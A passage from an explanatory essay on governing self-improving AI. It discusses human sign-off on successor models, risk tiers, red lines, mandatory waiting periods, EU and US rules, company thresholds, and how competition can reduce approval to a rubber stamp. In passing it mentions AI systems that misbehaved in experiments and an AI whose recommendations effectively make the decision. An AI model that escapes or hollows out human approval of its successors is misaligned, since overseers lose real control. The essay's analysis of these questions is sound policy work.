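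The sign-off workload is small. Suppose the builder tries its changes on copies of old requests, and the retailer bundles the good ones into a monthly release. A year with 12 releases, 12 changes to the tests, 6 new permissions, 4 revised briefs, 4 new builder versions and 2 restarts would require 40 human sign-offs. At three hours each, they would take 120 hours. More than 99% of the builder's changes would need no sign-off of their own.

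### How much say people should have over successor models

Few people would object to a finance director approving a payment limit. People disagree more about successor models, with positions ranging from requiring no human approval to banning self-improvement.

Some researchers are working towards full automation. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a five-level roadmap by 35 researchers, and Import AI (2026) reports on Intology, a start-up that aims to automate research and development. The best argument for full automation is that delay does harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not hold this position, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) illustrates the harm when it describes how his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If faster AI research brings such cures forward,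 waiting a month for sign-off also harms people. Sign-off may also protect nobody if the person signing cannot follow the work. This argument is most persuasive for research with a fixed score, where agents have already outperformed people. It is much weaker for deciding what a successor should be for, because no score settles that.

Drexler expects people to keep such choices because speed matters mostly in tactical decisions. Events might still move too fast for a committee, but a strategy can include instant responses that people approved in advance. His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for very fast retaliation. The retailer's managers could do the same on a small scale by signing a rule that stops all automatic refusals as soon as the refusal rate doubles.

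By this reasoning, training a successor is a strategic decision. It affects every later system, and because it takes months, a few days of thought add little delay. The case would weaken if a new generation took only a week, since the same few days would then be a large part of the cycle.

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), from the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, describes a procedure based on a similar division. Before a project begins, people sort the AI system's expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work goes ahead at full speed. Actions that are harder to reverse, including changes to how the next model is trained or to the tests it will face, need a written case and a person's approval. Creating or promoting a successor always needs a human signature. If the project freezes, only a person on an outside review panel can restart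 it, which prevents a manager from restarting it to meet a deadline.

Risk tiers also make people decide in advance how much risk they will accept, according to AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford. It is much easier to call a risk acceptable once the model is finished.

Ginns and colleagues tried the proposal on five hypothetical incidents, each modelled on something AI systems have done in experiments. Even in this test, which the designers ran themselves on paper, the procedure stopped only three incidents before they took effect. They prefer it to a moratorium because a moratorium would need a verifiable agreement among all leading developers in every major jurisdiction, which they do not expect.

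The International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a stricter rule in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", and it applies the same condition to creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. The condition on creating new systems matters because, in Drexler's picture of AI development, each system makes another and none has to alter itself, so a rule that covered only self-modification would never apply.

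"Assistance" also requires more than a signature. If agents designed, trained and tested a successor and a director only signed off on it, the company would have approval but not assistance. The statement does not specify how much help is enough. A second IDAIS statement later in 2024, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines.

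Amodei would add a compulsory wait. In September 2026 Amodei argued that AI companies had to slow down so that work on risks could keep up, and that progress would still seem fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that a much stronger new model should wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before it helps to build the next one. The effect depends on how fast development already is. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, the number of generations a year would be:

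| Time to build a generation | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A wait would therefore restrict development only mildly at today's pace, but severely in a runaway. However fast the machines became, a 90-day wait would allow no more than about four generations a year. The real slowdown would be smaller than the table suggests, because the older model could keep working during the wait. Pesce (2026), in *Delayed Neutrons*, makes a related argument by comparing AI development to a nuclear reactor. Operators can control a reactor only because some of its neutrons arrive late, which slows the chain reaction to a pace people can manage. Pesce thinks AI development has similar delays and that they are disappearing.

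A wait also needs a definition of "much stronger". If the limit were a 50% improvement, a company could make five improvements of 10% each and end up with a model 61% stronger without ever waiting. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that completed the wait.

Other groups want firmer limits now. In September 2026, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, and Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, called on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for companies to limit it immediately. Some people go further and want a ban. Their best argument is that sign-off has to work every time, because one mistaken approval could produce a system that people can no longer stop. A physics professor quoted in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026)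 called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes Meta's chief AI officer, who shares part of this worry and finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of self-improvement without any constraints.

Red lines on AI development are hard to define. One researcher in a survey cited by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the danger people fear. A ban on any AI contribution to AI development would outlaw most of the code Anthropic now writes. A ban on fully autonomous development would be easy to evade, since a company could pay someone to click "approve". A workable ban, like a sign-off requirement, therefore has to define real human approval.

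### What is binding now

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. The article mostly covers the ability to intervene. It requires sign-off mainly for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

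Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. Its original start date was August 2, 2026, but an amendment agreed that year moved it to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Refunds are not on the list, so the retailer would not have to follow the article even if it sold to customers in the EU. It also does not require anyone to approve a successor model, because it covers systems in use and not the process that makes them.

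AI companies have set their own thresholds for AI research, including two in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can do the research entirely by itself, or if it lets the company make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. At "Critical", OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

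The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds much like the "High" description. OpenAI still seems some way from "Critical" if its pace resembles Anthropic's, which METR estimated at about twice the earlier rate. METR thought Anthropic's July 2026 models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, but Anthropic disagreed. Each company wrote its own thresholds, measures its own models against them, and can revise them.

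None of the main US bills on the subject were law in early December 2026. Representative Ro Khanna is planning the Human Control Over AI Act, which would outlaw self-improving AI until the federal government has put safeguards in place and would introduce criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two others. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow.

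A company can use a new model internally for months to build its successor, so approval before public release would come late. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that rules triggered by public release do not cover the risk from this internal use. To cover it, a law would have to require approval before a model starts work on AI development.

### Competition and the empty signature

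Requiring human sign-off may change nothing if competition leaves the company unable to refuse. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic told investors that better training methods build on one another and that it expects Claude to discover such methods entirely by itself. If this is right, a company that lets its models start sooner gains a growing lead. Kornbluh notes that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing also warned that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

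This can happen even when the signer is careful. Suppose an AI company could spend a month checking a successor model before using it. The month would cost the company $10 million in idle staff and computers, and another $25 million in customers who move to a competitor. There is a 5% chance that the model has a serious fault, which the check would find. The fault would cost the company $60 million and everyone else $400 million.

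| What the company counts | Does the competitor wait too? | Cost of waiting | Expected loss avoided | Worth waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own losses | No | $35 million | $3 million | No |
| Its own losses | Yes | $10 million | $3 million | No |
| Everyone's losses | No | $35 million | $23 million | No |
| Everyone's losses | Yes | $10 million | $23 million | Yes |

A signer who understood the model perfectly would still approve it at once in three of the four cases. Waiting is the better choice only if the company counts the harm to other people and its competitor also waits. The 25 million dollars is a loss to the company but not to society, because the competitor gains it.

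The two problems need different remedies. Liability for harm makes a company count more of other people's losses, and so does giving sign-off to someone outside it, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposes. Neither stops a competitor from going ahead. That requires a rule that applies to all the leading companies, and each must be able to check that the others are obeying it. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has similarly said that a possible pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and to have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Import AI compares the necessary checks to nuclear arms control. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that more than 1,300 industry employees have signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for these checks.

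Critics doubt that the companies really want to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's proposal was not a genuine call to do so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company proposing the plan is in the lead. Competition does not always prevent delays, though. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei has since disclosed a delay in training. But Anthropic chose these delays itself, and a delay is easier for the leader than for a company trying to catch up.

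Drexler is probably right that senior people will keep the power to refuse, even under competition, but they may stop using it. An executive who approves every successor model within an hour keeps nearly all their formal authority, but the AI system that wrote the recommendation has in effect made the decision.

A company can look for this in its own records. Suppose a careful signer would refuse one request in ten. The chance that they would approve all 40 requests in a year is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. A year without a refusal is a warning, though it may only mean that staff fix weak proposals before submitting them. The retailer can check by slipping in a request that deserves a refusal, such as a new permission for the refund service to look up what a customer's neighbours have claimed. If the head of customer service approves it, the retailer should give her fewer requests to sign and more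 time for each.
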